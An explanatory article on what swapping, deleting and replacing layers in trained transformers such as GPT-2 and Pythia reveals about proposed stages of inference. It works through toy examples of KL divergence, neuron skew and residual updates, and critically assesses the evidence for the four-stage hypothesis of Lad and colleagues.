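# What swapping layers reveals about stages of inference in transformers

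## How a transformer produces a token, and what a layer swap changes

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Most of the computation happens in a stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12, and the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 has 80. The layers have the same design but different weights, the numbers set during training. Since 2024, several researchers have swapped, removed or duplicated layers in trained language models, without retraining them, and measured how much the predictions changed. Some interpret the pattern of damage as evidence that a model works in stages, with different kinds of work at different depths. Whether the pattern supports that interpretation depends on what a swap does to the computation.

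### From text to a probability distribution

A decoder-only transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and its successors, first splits a prompt such as "The capital of Norway is" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) divides the rest of the process into an embedding, a series of residual blocks (the layers) and an unembedding.

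The embedding is a lookup table that turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector for "is" initially contains no information about Norway. It is the first state of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps for each token position and that every layer updates by adding its output.

Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions. At the position of "is", an attention head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, forms a weighted sum of vectors derived from their residual streams, and adds the result to the stream at "is". This is how information about Norway can reach the last position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. It projects the vector up to a larger set of neurons, typically four times the width of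 the stream, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back down to the stream's width.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector at "is" and multiplies it by the output matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function converts these scores into a probability distribution. To generate text, a program picks a token from that distribution, such as "Oslo", appends it to the text and runs all the layers again. Experiments on layer order don't need to generate text. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) ran original and altered models over a million tokens of existing text and compared their output distributions.

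### Why layers can run out of order at all

A layer takes in a vector x and passes on x + f(x), where f is everything the layer computes from x. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) gives this update for models that normalize the input to each layer but not the residual stream itself, as the large majority of leading models do. The computation inside f varies slightly between models. GPT-2 runs the MLP after attention, so the MLP's input includes what attention added. Pythia, a family of open models built for research, runs both on the same input and adds the two results. In either case, a swap moves the whole layer.

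Layers can be rearranged partly because they all have the same shape. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) identifies this as the condition for testing swaps, since the blocks have identical architecture but different weights, and any block fits any slot. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, for instance, each of the 32 layers has 202 million parameters and accepts and returns a vector of the same length.

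Matching shapes guarantee only that the altered model will run. For the output to make sense, a layer must also be able to use a vector that it never received in training, which is where the shared residual stream matters. In a plain network, where each layer passes on only f(x), nothing in training encourages layer 2 to produce output that layer 4 could use. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, contrast this with residual networks and suggest that residual connections may push the middle layers towards a common representation. With the residual update, the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus the sum of all the corrections so far. If layer 3 is removed, layer 4 still receives the embedding and the corrections from layers 1 and 2. As Elhage and colleagues observe, information added to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it.

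Moving a layer changes the total only because each f depends on the incoming vector. If the corrections stayed the same, they would add up to the same total in any order. But the moved layers compute their corrections from unfamiliar vectors, which changes the input to every later layer. This happens at all token positions at once, so later attention heads also draw on altered vectors from earlier in the text.

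Some recent models have departed from the simple update. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, describes a residual stream several times the usual width, with a learned matrix that mixes the parallel streams between layers. *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a multi-stream design, but still describes the plain form as the backbone of modern language models. In a model with learned mixing, "skip this layer" can mean dropping the layer's correction but keeping the mixing step, or dropping both. Lad and colleagues, Sun and colleagues and Garcia all worked on single-stream models, where this ambiguity does not arise.

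### Deletion, swap and replacement

A model with five layers normally runs them in the order 1-2-3-4-5. Deleting layer 3 gives 1-2-4-5, so the stream passes from layer 2 to layer 4 unchanged. Swapping layers 3 and 4 gives 1-2-4-3-5, and both layers still run once. Replacing layer 3 with a copy of layer 4 gives 1-2-4-4-5, so layer 4 runs twice and layer 3 does not run.

The table below shows the vector that reaches layer 5 in each case, where x is the stream after layer 2. The last column evaluates the formulas for a toy model in which the stream is a single number, x = 10, layer 3 always adds 2, and layer 4 adds a tenth of its input.

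| Intervention | Order | Stream that reaches layer 5 | Toy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1-2-3-4-5 | x + f₃(x) + f₄(x + f₃(x)) | 13.2 |
| Deletion | 1-2-4-5 | x + f₄(x) | 11.0 |
| Swap | 1-2-4-3-5 | x + f₄(x) + f₃(x + f₄(x)) | 13.0 |
| Replacement | 1-2-4-4-5 | x + f₄(x) + f₄(x + f₄(x)) | 12.1 |

The swap comes closest in the toy model because it keeps both corrections and changes only the input layer 4 uses to compute its correction. If layer 4 had also added a fixed amount, the two layers would commute and the swap would have changed nothing. Real layers may not behave this way, but the formulas show that the three interventions test different things. Roughly as Garcia puts it, deletion tests how much a layer contributes when the others are present, replacement tests whether one layer's function can substitute for another's, and a swap tests whether the order of the two matters.

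Lad and colleagues paired their swaps with deletions, so the swap 1-2-4-3-5 is matched with the deletion 1-2-4-5. Layers 1, 2 and 4 receive identical inputs in both runs, and the only difference before layer 5 is that the swapped model adds layer 3's correction. If the swapped model stays closer to the original than the model without layer 3 does, then layer 3 still does something useful with a vector that layer 4 has already altered.

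Deleting a layer assumes that zero is the right replacement for its output. If the layer's average output is far from zero, later layers may depend on that constant offset, and deletion removes it along with everything that varies from token to token. Belrose and colleagues raise this problem for the logit lens, described below, and it applies equally to a deleted layer. The usual alternative, mean ablation, replaces the layer's output with its average. Lad and colleagues chose zero to keep the deletions comparable with the swaps, so some of the damage they record from deletion may come from losing the average.

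Replacement can go in either direction. Copying layer 4 over layer 3 gives 1-2-4-4-5, and copying layer 3 over layer 4 gives 1-2-3-3-5. Garcia measures both and keeps the worse result. The papers also use different terms. Garcia calls exchanging two layers "interchange" and uses "swap" in his notation for replacement, while Sun and colleagues refer to "switching" and "skipping" layers.

### Two measures of damage

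KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the altered model's distribution q lies from the original model's distribution p at a given position. For each token in the vocabulary one multiplies the original probability by the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and adds up the results:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) )

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Top-1 agreement is a cruder measure that gives the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first.

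Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "Oslo", "Bergen" and "the", and a layer swap changed their probabilities at two positions. The probabilities below are invented and listed in that order.

| Text so far | Original | After the swap | KL (nats) | Same top token? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Norway is | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.085 | yes |
| They spent the summer in | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.40, 0.25 | 0.007 | no |

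For the sentence about the capital, the sum is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.50) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.30) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.20) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 = 0.085. Exchanging p and q would give 0.092, so the direction has to be fixed in advance. Garcia puts the original model first. Over the two positions, the mean KL divergence is 0.046 nats and the top-1 agreement is 50%.

The two measures differ on which position changed more. At the first, a fifth of the probability moved away from "Oslo", but it remained the top token. At the second, almost no probability moved, but the top token changed because the leading candidates were nearly tied. Reporting both measures is useful because top-1 agreement misses lost confidence and exaggerates close calls, while KL divergence does the opposite. Garcia sorts layer pairs by their mean KL divergence under replacement, counting a value below 0.05 nats as strong similarity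 and one of 0.10 or more as dissimilarity. The toy example would meet the threshold for strong similarity even though half of its top tokens changed. By comparison, a model that had been certain of one token and then spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 would score ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats.

Both measures compare the altered model with the original and don't use the correct answer, so the altered model can match the original fully, including all its mistakes.

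Swaps and deletions show their effect only at the output, so researchers often use the logit lens, introduced in 2020, to see how a prediction develops across layers. It takes the residual stream after an intermediate layer, normalizes it and multiplies it by the model's own output matrix, as though the remaining layers had added nothing. This gives a provisional distribution over next tokens at each depth, and the KL divergence between that and the final distribution measures how close the two are. On GPT-2 the provisional predictions approach the final one fairly steadily. The lens is less reliable on some other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in two open models, BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top guess was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, another open model, its average predictions differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits at most depths,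 which they call a systematic bias towards some tokens. To correct for these problems, they developed the tuned lens, which trains a small linear correction for each layer before applying the output matrix. A flat stretch in a logit-lens curve can therefore mean that the layers there make no progress towards a prediction, or that they make progress in a form the output matrix cannot decode.

### What would count as a stage

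*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) credits Lad and colleagues with the phrase "stages of inference", and describes layers as having distinct behaviours that change sharply with depth. Any stack of layers has an early part and a late part, so the word "stage" is easy to apply loosely. A claim about stages seems to need to meet at least three conditions before experiments could refute it.

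Neighbouring layers within a stage must do similar work, by some measure chosen beforehand. One candidate, from the paper on looped models, is a mixing score, which measures how evenly attention spreads over the preceding tokens. It is close to 0 when each position attends to a single token and 1 when each attends to all of them equally. A run of layers with similar scores, followed by a run with different ones, would be some evidence for stages. But two layers that look alike may be working largely independently rather than carrying out a step together. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) examines the computation that layers produce only in combination, and reports that across seven models, pairs of layers with more similar representations tended to have less of it.

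The stages must also have boundaries that researchers can locate. Lad and colleagues caution that their boundaries are approximate and that one layer may take part in several stages. This makes the claim harder to test, but still testable, because a boundary several layers wide is a finding if independent measurements put it at about the same depth. If each measurement changes at a different depth, the boundaries are artifacts of the measurements.

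Finally, order has to matter across the boundary between stages. If one stage prepares material for the next, swapping two layers from opposite sides of the boundary should degrade the model's output more than swapping two from the same side. This is the condition that a swap can test directly. A model with 24 layers has 23 adjacent pairs, and if it works in four stages with sharp boundaries, exactly three of those pairs straddle a boundary. Swapping those three pairs should do more damage than swapping the others. If it doesn't, the case for the boundaries has to rest on other evidence.

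Researchers interpret the experiments in three competing ways. In *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad and colleagues hold that a model passes through four stages: detokenization, which joins word fragments into meaningful units; feature engineering, which builds up a description of the context; prediction ensembling, which turns that description into candidate next tokens; and residual calibration, which adjusts the final probabilities. The name "residual calibration" comes from the 2025 NeurIPS version of the paper, and earlier versions call this stage "residual sharpening". Sun and colleagues divide the model into a beginning, a long middle and an end, and hold that the middle layers share one representation but perform different operations on it. Belrose and colleagues adopt a view called iterative inference, in which every layer slightly improves the same running prediction and the model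 doesn't need stages.

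## What happens when neighbouring layers are swapped or deleted

If every layer refines the same running prediction, a model should still work without almost any one of them. Belrose and colleagues tested this in 2023 by deleting single layers from trained transformers. Earlier work on image recognition had shown that ResNets, which have residual connections, still work after a deletion, but comparable networks without those connections do not. In the transformers, only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text.

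Deleting a layer can't show whether the order of the layers matters. In 2024, Lad and colleagues compared deletions and swaps in the same models and on the same text.

### The protocol

The main results cover four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Every adjacent pair of layers was swapped and every layer was deleted, one intervention at a time, for a total of 224 swaps and 232 deletions across the eight models.

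| Model | Layers | Adjacent swaps | Parameters per layer (millions, approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 23 | 13 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 35 | 20 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 47 | 31 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 23 | 13 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 23 | 50 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 31 | 79 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 31 | 201 |

The last column is an estimate. In these models a layer of width d has about 12d² parameters, a third of them in attention and the rest in the MLP.

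Every altered model processed one million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. The Pile is Pythia's training data and includes an open reconstruction of GPT-2's, so neither family was tested on unfamiliar material, which could have added errors. When a layer moved, its normalization moved with it.

Each swap has a matching deletion, which removes the earlier layer of the pair. For example, swapping layers 3 and 4 gives 1-2-4-3-5, and deleting layer 3 gives 1-2-4-5. Comparing the two models isolates what layer 3 contributes when it runs one place late. The comparison doesn't measure how much running layer 4 too early harms performance, because layer 4 runs early in both models. The last layer is never the earlier member of a pair, so its deletion has no matching swap.

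Lad and colleagues plotted KL divergence, top-1 agreement and the change in entropy. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

H(p) = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

In the invented example about the capital of Norway, entropy rose from 0.80 to 1.03 nats as the model became less confident in "Oslo". In the example about the summer, entropy stayed the same because two probabilities only swapped places.

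The 2025 version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, adds Jin Hwa Lee as an author. The 2024 version had already included three of Microsoft's Phi models in some of its other measurements. The 2025 version adds models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, for a total of sixteen, and three benchmarks with known answers. In HellaSwag, a model picks the likeliest ending for a short passage. ARC-Easy asks school science questions, and LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage that makes sense only in its wider context. These benchmarks complement top-1 agreement, which doesn't count a correct answer that the original model missed. LAMBADA is a stricter test than HellaSwag because it offers no list of options. In HellaSwag, a model only has to rank the correct ending above three others, which it can do even if its distribution over the whole vocabulary has changed considerably.

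### Damage by depth

Deleting the first layer, or swapping it with the second, is catastrophic. The entropy of the altered model's predictions becomes very high, moving towards the maximum, which is 10.8 nats for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A model that confidently predicted the same token at every position would also have a large KL divergence from the original model and low agreement with it, but its entropy would be close to zero.

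Layer 2 works directly on the raw embeddings whether layer 1 is deleted or swapped with it. The swapped model then runs layer 1 and adds its correction, but the output is still poor. Layer 1's contribution must therefore depend on running before layer 2 or on receiving the input it had in training. Lad and colleagues regard layer 1 as an extension of the embedding, which is one of several possible explanations.

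The middle layers tolerate both interventions. Lad and colleagues report that swaps there do less harm than the matched deletions in all the models, so on average a middle layer that runs one place late still makes a useful correction. They take this as evidence that some of the model's operations commute, though they say this needs further experiments. Earlier tests on vision transformers, which process images, gave similar results. Deletion may do more harm partly because it removes the layer's average output, which a swapped layer still adds.

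Swapping the last two layers affects the two model families differently. In Pythia models, it has a catastrophic, high-entropy effect similar to that of moving the first layer, while GPT-2 models largely keep their predictions. Some general statements in *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* omit this difference. The introduction lists sensitivity to deletion and swapping among the signs of the final stage, and the abstract groups the final layers with the early ones as the places where interventions do the most damage. The GPT-2 models, which make up half of the models in the main experiment, are exceptions when their last two layers are swapped.

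Lad and colleagues also removed only the attention or only the MLP from individual layers of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B. In both models, removing an MLP from one of the final layers increased the KL divergence. GPT-2 XL therefore seems to depend on its late MLPs, even though swapping its last two layers has little effect.

### What the 72 to 95% figure covers

In the study's best-known result, models retain 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy after a deletion or a swap, without any retraining. The 2025 abstract specifies top-1 prediction accuracy, but the main results plot top-1 agreement, which is how often the altered model's top prediction matches the original model's, rather than how often it is correct.

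The share of the original model's accuracy that an altered model retains can differ from how often the two models agree. Suppose the original model predicts the next token correctly 45% of the time. If the altered model retains 72% of that accuracy, it is correct 32% of the time. If it instead agrees with the original at 72% of positions, its accuracy could in principle be anywhere between 17% and 73%, depending on whether the 28% of predictions that changed were right before or after the intervention. In practice most changes probably make the prediction worse, but we can't tell that from agreement alone.

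Neither abstract lists the interventions behind the range. If 72% is the lowest value for any single intervention, the range can't include interventions on the first layer or the swap of Pythia's last two layers, since a model with very high-entropy output would not keep nearly three-quarters of its top predictions. The range would then cover deletions and swaps of interior layers, along with any interventions at the ends of the stack that leave most of GPT-2's top predictions unchanged.

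An average over all of a model's layers could fall within the range even if deleting the first layer changed every prediction. If a 12-layer model kept none of its predictions when the first layer was deleted and 95% when any other single layer was deleted, the average would be 87%. For a 48-layer model, it would be 93%. The abstracts do not describe the figure as an average, but whether or not it is one, the range does not guarantee that a model will keep that share of its predictions when an arbitrary layer is deleted.

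Even inside the range, the changes are substantial. At 95% agreement, an intervention changes the top token at 50,000 of the million positions, and at 72% it changes 280,000. These scores come from existing text, where the model is given the correct preceding tokens at each position. If the model instead generated text by always taking the top token, one difference would change the input for every later token. Under the rough approximation that positions are independent, the chance of reproducing 20 tokens in a row would be about 36% at 95% agreement and about 0.1% at 72%. The models are robust in that their predictions remain recognizably related to the original ones, but an altered model would not usually write the same text.

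### Why GPT-2 is sturdier than Pythia

Lad and colleagues suspect two reasons for GPT-2's robustness to layer deletion. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each training step. This discourages a network from relying on any one activation and probably makes it more redundant. GPT-2 models also have fewer parameters per layer, so deleting a layer removes less of the model. The researchers did not run an experiment to separate the two explanations.

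Layer size can't be the whole explanation. A swap removes no parameters, so the argument about deletion doesn't explain what happens when the last two layers are swapped. The sample also includes GPT-2 Medium and Pythia 410M, which both have 24 layers of about 13 million parameters each. If these two models differ in the way their families do, something other than layer size must be responsible.

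That makes dropout the better candidate, but the two model families also differ in other ways. GPT-2 runs its MLP after attention, while Pythia runs the two in parallel, and the families were trained on different text. A cleaner test would train one architecture with and without dropout, then apply the same interventions to both versions.

Dropout does not seem necessary for robustness in general. Pythia's middle layers tolerate deletions and swaps even though the models were trained without it. Belrose and colleagues also point out that ResNets can tolerate losing layers even when trained without stochastic depth, a related technique that drops whole layers at random.

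The 2024 abstract, but not the 2025 one, includes the broader claim that models with more layers are more robust. This is hard to attribute to depth alone, because the deeper models in the GPT-2 family are also wider and have more parameters. A single layer is also a twelfth of the stack in GPT-2 Small but only one forty-eighth in GPT-2 XL, so the same intervention is proportionally smaller in the deeper model.

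### What a moved layer adds to the residual stream

The measures of damage compare only the final predictions. In an appendix, Lad and colleagues also compared the vectors that the altered models' layers add to the residual stream. They focused on Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, which have similar numbers of parameters but 24 and 48 layers respectively, and analysed attention and MLP outputs separately.

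They used cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors, not their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors that are orthogonal (at right angles). Two random directions in Pythia 1.4B's 2,048-dimensional stream would typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so one would expect unrelated outputs to be nearly orthogonal.

When layers 3 and 4 are swapped, layer 4 runs before layer 3 and receives x, the residual stream after layer 2. The table shows the three measures for layer 4, with each layer's output simplified to a single vector.

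| Measure | Vectors compared | What a high value would show |
|---|---|---|
| Self-similarity | f₄(x) and f₄(x + f₃(x)) | Layer 4 adds much the same vector in its new position as in its old one |
| Index similarity | f₄(x) and f₃(x) | Layer 4 adds much the same vector as the layer it replaced |
| Adjacent similarity | f₃(x) and f₄(x + f₃(x)) | The two layers add similar vectors in the unaltered model |

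Lad and colleagues describe self-similarity as a layer's stubbornness and index similarity as its flexibility. Adjacent similarity is the baseline, because neighbouring layers that already do the same work will look interchangeable after any swap.

To see why the distinction is useful, suppose the stream needs a correction of 3 in one coordinate and 1 in another, and each layer fixes whichever coordinate is further off. In the normal order, layer 3 adds (3, 0) and layer 4 adds (0, 1). If layer 4 runs first, it adds (3, 0), just as layer 3 would have done. Index similarity is then 1, and the other two measures are 0.

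Suppose instead that layer 3 always fixes the first coordinate and layer 4 always fixes the second. Layer 4 then adds (0, 1) wherever it runs, so self-similarity is 1 and the other two measures are 0. The cosines could therefore distinguish layers that share a job from layers with separate jobs, but KL divergence couldn't, because the swap leaves the final total at (3, 1) under both rules.

In the first half of both models, the MLPs look more like layers that share a function. Their index similarity is higher than both their self-similarity and their adjacent similarity, which Lad and colleagues take as evidence for iterative inference. The pattern is stronger in Pythia 1.4B, possibly because it has fewer layers for this part of the computation.

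In the second half of the stack, the index and adjacent similarities of the MLPs fall towards zero while self-similarity stays high. Each MLP keeps adding its own kind of vector, unrelated to what its neighbours add. Lad and colleagues interpret this as specialization. They also take the change, about halfway through the stack (around layer 12 in Pythia 1.4B and layer 24 in GPT-2 XL), as the boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling.

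Attention also changes at about this depth, but in opposite directions in the two models. In Pythia 1.4B, the attention outputs move towards orthogonality and their self-similarity declines, so they become more sensitive to position. In GPT-2 XL, the outputs become more alike, with high self-similarity and high index similarity. Lad and colleagues attribute this redundancy to GPT-2 XL's larger number of layers, which would let it refine its output more gradually. They also say that all the plots show a sharp fall in index similarity around the midpoint, which is hard to reconcile with their description of GPT-2 XL's attention. The evidence that the two models share a boundary comes mainly from the MLPs.

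High self-similarity is weaker evidence of specialization than it may seem. Suppose layer 3's correction is orthogonal to the stream it joins and a tenth as long. Running layer 4 before layer 3 then changes the direction of layer 4's input by less than 6 degrees. Many layers would produce nearly the same output after such a small change, whatever their function. The fall in index similarity is more informative, because index similarity compares two different layers that receive the same x.

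These cosines are the main evidence from swaps for a boundary inside the stack. The damage curves separate the ends from the middle, but Lad and colleagues describe no peak near the halfway point, where a swap across a boundary should do more damage than the swaps on either side. A change in what the MLPs add may still mark a real change in their work, but there is no evidence from the swaps that layer order matters more there than elsewhere in the middle. The analysis also covers only two models, each with about 1.5 billion parameters, so it can't show whether the change stays at half depth in smaller or larger ones.

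## The case for four stages of inference

Layer swaps and deletions divide a model into three regions, with two sensitive ends and a tolerant middle. Lad and colleagues propose four stages, so they need other evidence for at least one boundary and for most of their account of what each stage does. They measured which tokens the attention heads draw on, which tokens the MLP neurons make more likely, and what a simple classifier can recover from the residual stream at each depth. The 2024 version of their paper summarizes the hypothesis roughly as follows, though the fourth stage is given its later name here.

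| Stage | Proposed work | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Catastrophic damage from deletion and swapping |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of the text from context | Little progress towards a prediction, but large gains in what classifiers can read from the stream; attention does much of the work |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn those features into plausible next tokens, using many components at once | MLPs matter more; prediction neurons appear; the provisional prediction rapidly approaches the final one |
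| Residual calibration | Remove features that only add noise to the prediction | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons |

Only the first signature in the table comes from moving or deleting layers.

### Detokenization

A tokenizer might split "Trondheim" into "Tr", "ond" and "heim". These fragments mean little alone, so the model has to combine them before it can use what it has learned about the city. Attention reaches only backwards, so the model can't form the combined representation before the last fragment. This process, called detokenization, also combines the words in longer names, such as a first name and a surname.

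If early layers do this work, their attention heads should concentrate on nearby tokens. Lad and colleagues measured the share of attention going to the previous five positions. At position 500, a head that spread its attention evenly would give those positions about 1%. Attention was more local in early layers than in later ones. In the first few layers, attention also added longer vectors to the residual stream than the MLPs did.

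They also point to a "subjoiner" head in Pythia 2.8B, at layer 2, head 5, which links the fragments of a word. (The paper's plots number layers from zero, so this is probably the third layer.) This head shows that one model has a component near its start that joins fragments. The average over all heads is less specific evidence, because local attention has other uses. For example, a head that helps predict a verb when the previous token is "to" is just as local as one that joins fragments. Later patching experiments, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another, test word building more directly.

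The swap evidence fits this account poorly. Catastrophic damage is the listed signature of detokenization, but among the early layers it occurs only when the first layer is involved. Lad and colleagues regard that layer as an extension of the embedding and say that the joining of fragments begins immediately after it. In Pythia, the first layer's MLP cannot help join fragments, because it runs in parallel with attention and so has access only to the current token. The subjoiner head also sits above the first layer. The layers that seem to join fragments are therefore mostly layers that a model can lose or swap with little damage, and the first layer, where the damage is catastrophic, does something that comes before the joining.

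### Feature engineering

In the next stage, the model computes properties of the text that could help to predict the next token or later ones, such as the sentiment of a review or the country a city belongs to. Lad and colleagues rely here largely on earlier research that used probing, patching and steering. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a layer's activations to see whether they contain some property. Patching tests whether an activation matters by copying it into another run of the model, and steering adds a chosen vector to the stream to shift the output in some direction.

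Earlier work with these methods points to the early and middle layers. Probes for places and dates improve greatly but smoothly across these layers, and the MLPs there matter for recalling facts. Steering and patching experiments on sentiment, the truth of statements, and simple functions inferred from examples have their largest effects at similar depths. Because patching and steering are interventions, they provide causal evidence, but each finding concerns a particular kind of feature. Together, the findings show that the model has usable features by the middle layers, but not whether all the layers in that region do similar work.

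For the 2025 version, Jin Hwa Lee added a probe based on Word-in-Context (WiC), a dataset of sentence pairs that share a word. The task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "she fished from the bank" and "she borrowed from the bank". Across all five model families, accuracy rises gradually, peaks around the middle layers and then declines. This is consistent with the idea that models first work out what words mean in context and later lose some of that information to make room for a prediction.

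The effect is small, however. Accuracy ranges from 52% to 62% for most families and reaches 64% for Llama 3.2, on a task where guessing would score 50%. This may be partly because these models process text from left to right. In "the bank of the river", the clue comes after "bank", so the vector at "bank" can't contain it in any layer. That would lower the whole curve without necessarily moving its peak. But a curve that climbs slowly to a broad peak doesn't show where feature engineering starts or stops.

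In these layers, probes find more and more information in the stream, but the logit lens's provisional prediction gets little closer to the final one. Lad and colleagues conclude that the model is producing features here but not yet using them to choose a token. However, work on the tuned lens showed that the output matrix, which the logit lens uses to read out predictions, can miss progress that a layer makes in another form.

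One sentence in the June 2025 text confusingly describes the KL divergence in the feature-engineering stage as low. Low divergence would mean that the prediction was already close to its final form, which is the opposite of the claim. The plots appear to show high divergence at these depths. The next subsection also places the steepest fall later, alongside the rise in prediction neurons, and the divergence could hardly fall steeply there if it were already low. The 2024 version says that there is very little progress towards a prediction, which is probably what the 2025 sentence was meant to say.

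### Prediction ensembling

According to the hypothesis, the model starts converting its features into candidate next tokens about halfway through the stack. Many components each raise or lower the scores of certain tokens, and their combined effects determine the final prediction. Such an ensemble would explain why removing one layer does little harm, and Lad and colleagues cite the robustness of the middle layers as a reason for proposing it. However, the robust region starts near the bottom of the stack, so robustness can't show that ensembling begins halfway up.

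The more specific evidence comes from individual MLP neurons. A neuron has a fixed output vector, w, which the MLP scales by the neuron's activation and adds to the residual stream. Multiplying w by the model's output matrix gives one number, z, for each token in the vocabulary. z measures how strongly the neuron would raise or lower that token's score if the neuron's output skipped the later layers.

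For most neurons, these numbers form something like a bell curve and single out no particular tokens. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a small set of tokens, and a suppression neuron strongly lowers them. To find both kinds automatically, Lad and colleagues used a procedure that Gurnee had developed with others for GPT-2. It relies on two statistics, where μ is the mean of z over the vocabulary and σ is its standard deviation:

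skew = mean of ((z − μ)/σ)³

kurtosis = mean of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴

Kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from the rest. Skew is positive when the outliers lie above the mean and negative when they lie below it. The toy neurons in this table act on a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens.

| Effect on token scores | Skew | Kurtosis | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve over all tokens | 0 | 3 | Neither |
| Raises 100 tokens by 1, leaves the rest | 9.8 | 98 | Prediction |
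| Lowers 100 tokens by 1, leaves the rest | −9.8 | 98 | Suppression |
| Raises 50 tokens by 1, lowers 50 by 1 | 0 | 100 | Neither |

The last neuron strongly affects specific tokens, but the procedure counts it as neither type because its effects are balanced.

Prediction neurons become common in the second half of the model, and their density peaks at roughly 85% of its depth. The logit-lens KL divergence falls fastest as their density rises. In the best-performing Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons. Lad and colleagues put these densities at 5 to 8 times those in GPT-2 and 3 to 7 times those in Pythia.

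Phi-1 has fewer prediction neurons than the later Phi models, and its KL divergence falls less steeply. This relationship doesn't hold between GPT-2 and Pythia. The reported ratios imply prediction neuron densities of very roughly 2 to 5% in GPT-2 and 2 to 8% in Pythia, yet GPT-2's divergence falls more steeply. The number of prediction neurons therefore can't be the only thing that determines how quickly a prediction forms.

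Even within one model, the match between the two curves is weaker evidence than it looks, because both depend on the output matrix. The procedure uses that matrix to find neurons whose vectors line up with particular tokens, and the logit lens applies the same matrix to the residual stream. A layer with many such neurons will tend to change the logit lens's output more or less by construction. Neurons near the top of the stack also have few or no later layers to translate what they write, so they have to write in a form the output matrix can use. Prediction neurons should therefore become somewhat more common with depth whether or not the model has stages. A sharp rise at a consistent depth is more informative than their being common in late layers.

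In Llama and Qwen models, the weights alone can't show whether a neuron with positive skew more often raises or lowers the scores of its tokens. A neuron's activation in these models is the product of two signals and can be strongly negative. Whenever it is negative, the neuron lowers those scores. GPT-2, Pythia and Phi use an activation function that is almost never far below zero, so a neuron that writes towards a token nearly always raises that token's score.

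#### The "-ing" probe

To test the idea of an ensemble, Lad and colleagues trained linear probes on GPT-2 XL to predict whether the final token of a text ends in "-ing". Some probes used the activation of a single prediction or suppression neuron associated with that ending, and others combined the activations of several. The best single neurons were suppression neurons and did about as well as the model itself. Combinations of prediction neurons were more accurate than any single neuron and occasionally more accurate than the model.

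The gain from combining neurons shows that they don't all make the same mistakes. Three independent voters who are each right 70% of the time reach 78% by majority vote, while three who always agree stay at 70%. The neurons therefore carry partly separate information about the ending, like the members of a useful ensemble.

The probe, though, learns its own weights for combining the neurons. The model may use quite different weights or draw mainly on other components. The probe's advantage over the model is also less surprising than it sounds, since the probe was trained to answer a single yes-or-no question and the model was trained to choose among about 50,000 tokens. Silencing these neurons one by one and then together would test more directly whether their effects add up inside the model. The experiment also covers only one word ending and one model.

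#### Longer MLP outputs

The norm of MLP outputs grows towards the end of the stack in all sixteen models and peaks in the final layers. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that MLPs contribute more in the last two stages. They also cite earlier experiments that trained GPT-2-style models with attention and MLP sublayers in different orders. The best models had more attention near the start and more MLPs near the end. Each model had its order from the start of training, so the result is about which order is easiest to learn with, which can't be tested by swapping layers in a trained model.

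The length of an MLP's output is hard to interpret without the length of the stream it is added to. Adding an orthogonal vector of length 3 to a stream of length 20 turns the stream by about 9 degrees, while adding one of length 10 to a stream of length 100 turns it by only about 6 degrees. Later layers normalize the stream before they use it, so its direction matters more than its length. If MLP outputs get longer in later layers, the late MLPs could therefore have more influence, about the same or less.

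### Residual calibration

Prediction neurons become less common over roughly the last 10% of the layers, but the provisional prediction keeps approaching the final one, in some models faster than before. Suppression neurons increase sharply at about the same point and eventually outnumber prediction neurons, while the entropy of the provisional prediction generally declines. Lad and colleagues infer that a different mechanism takes over, removing features that are no longer useful and lowering the scores of unlikely tokens.

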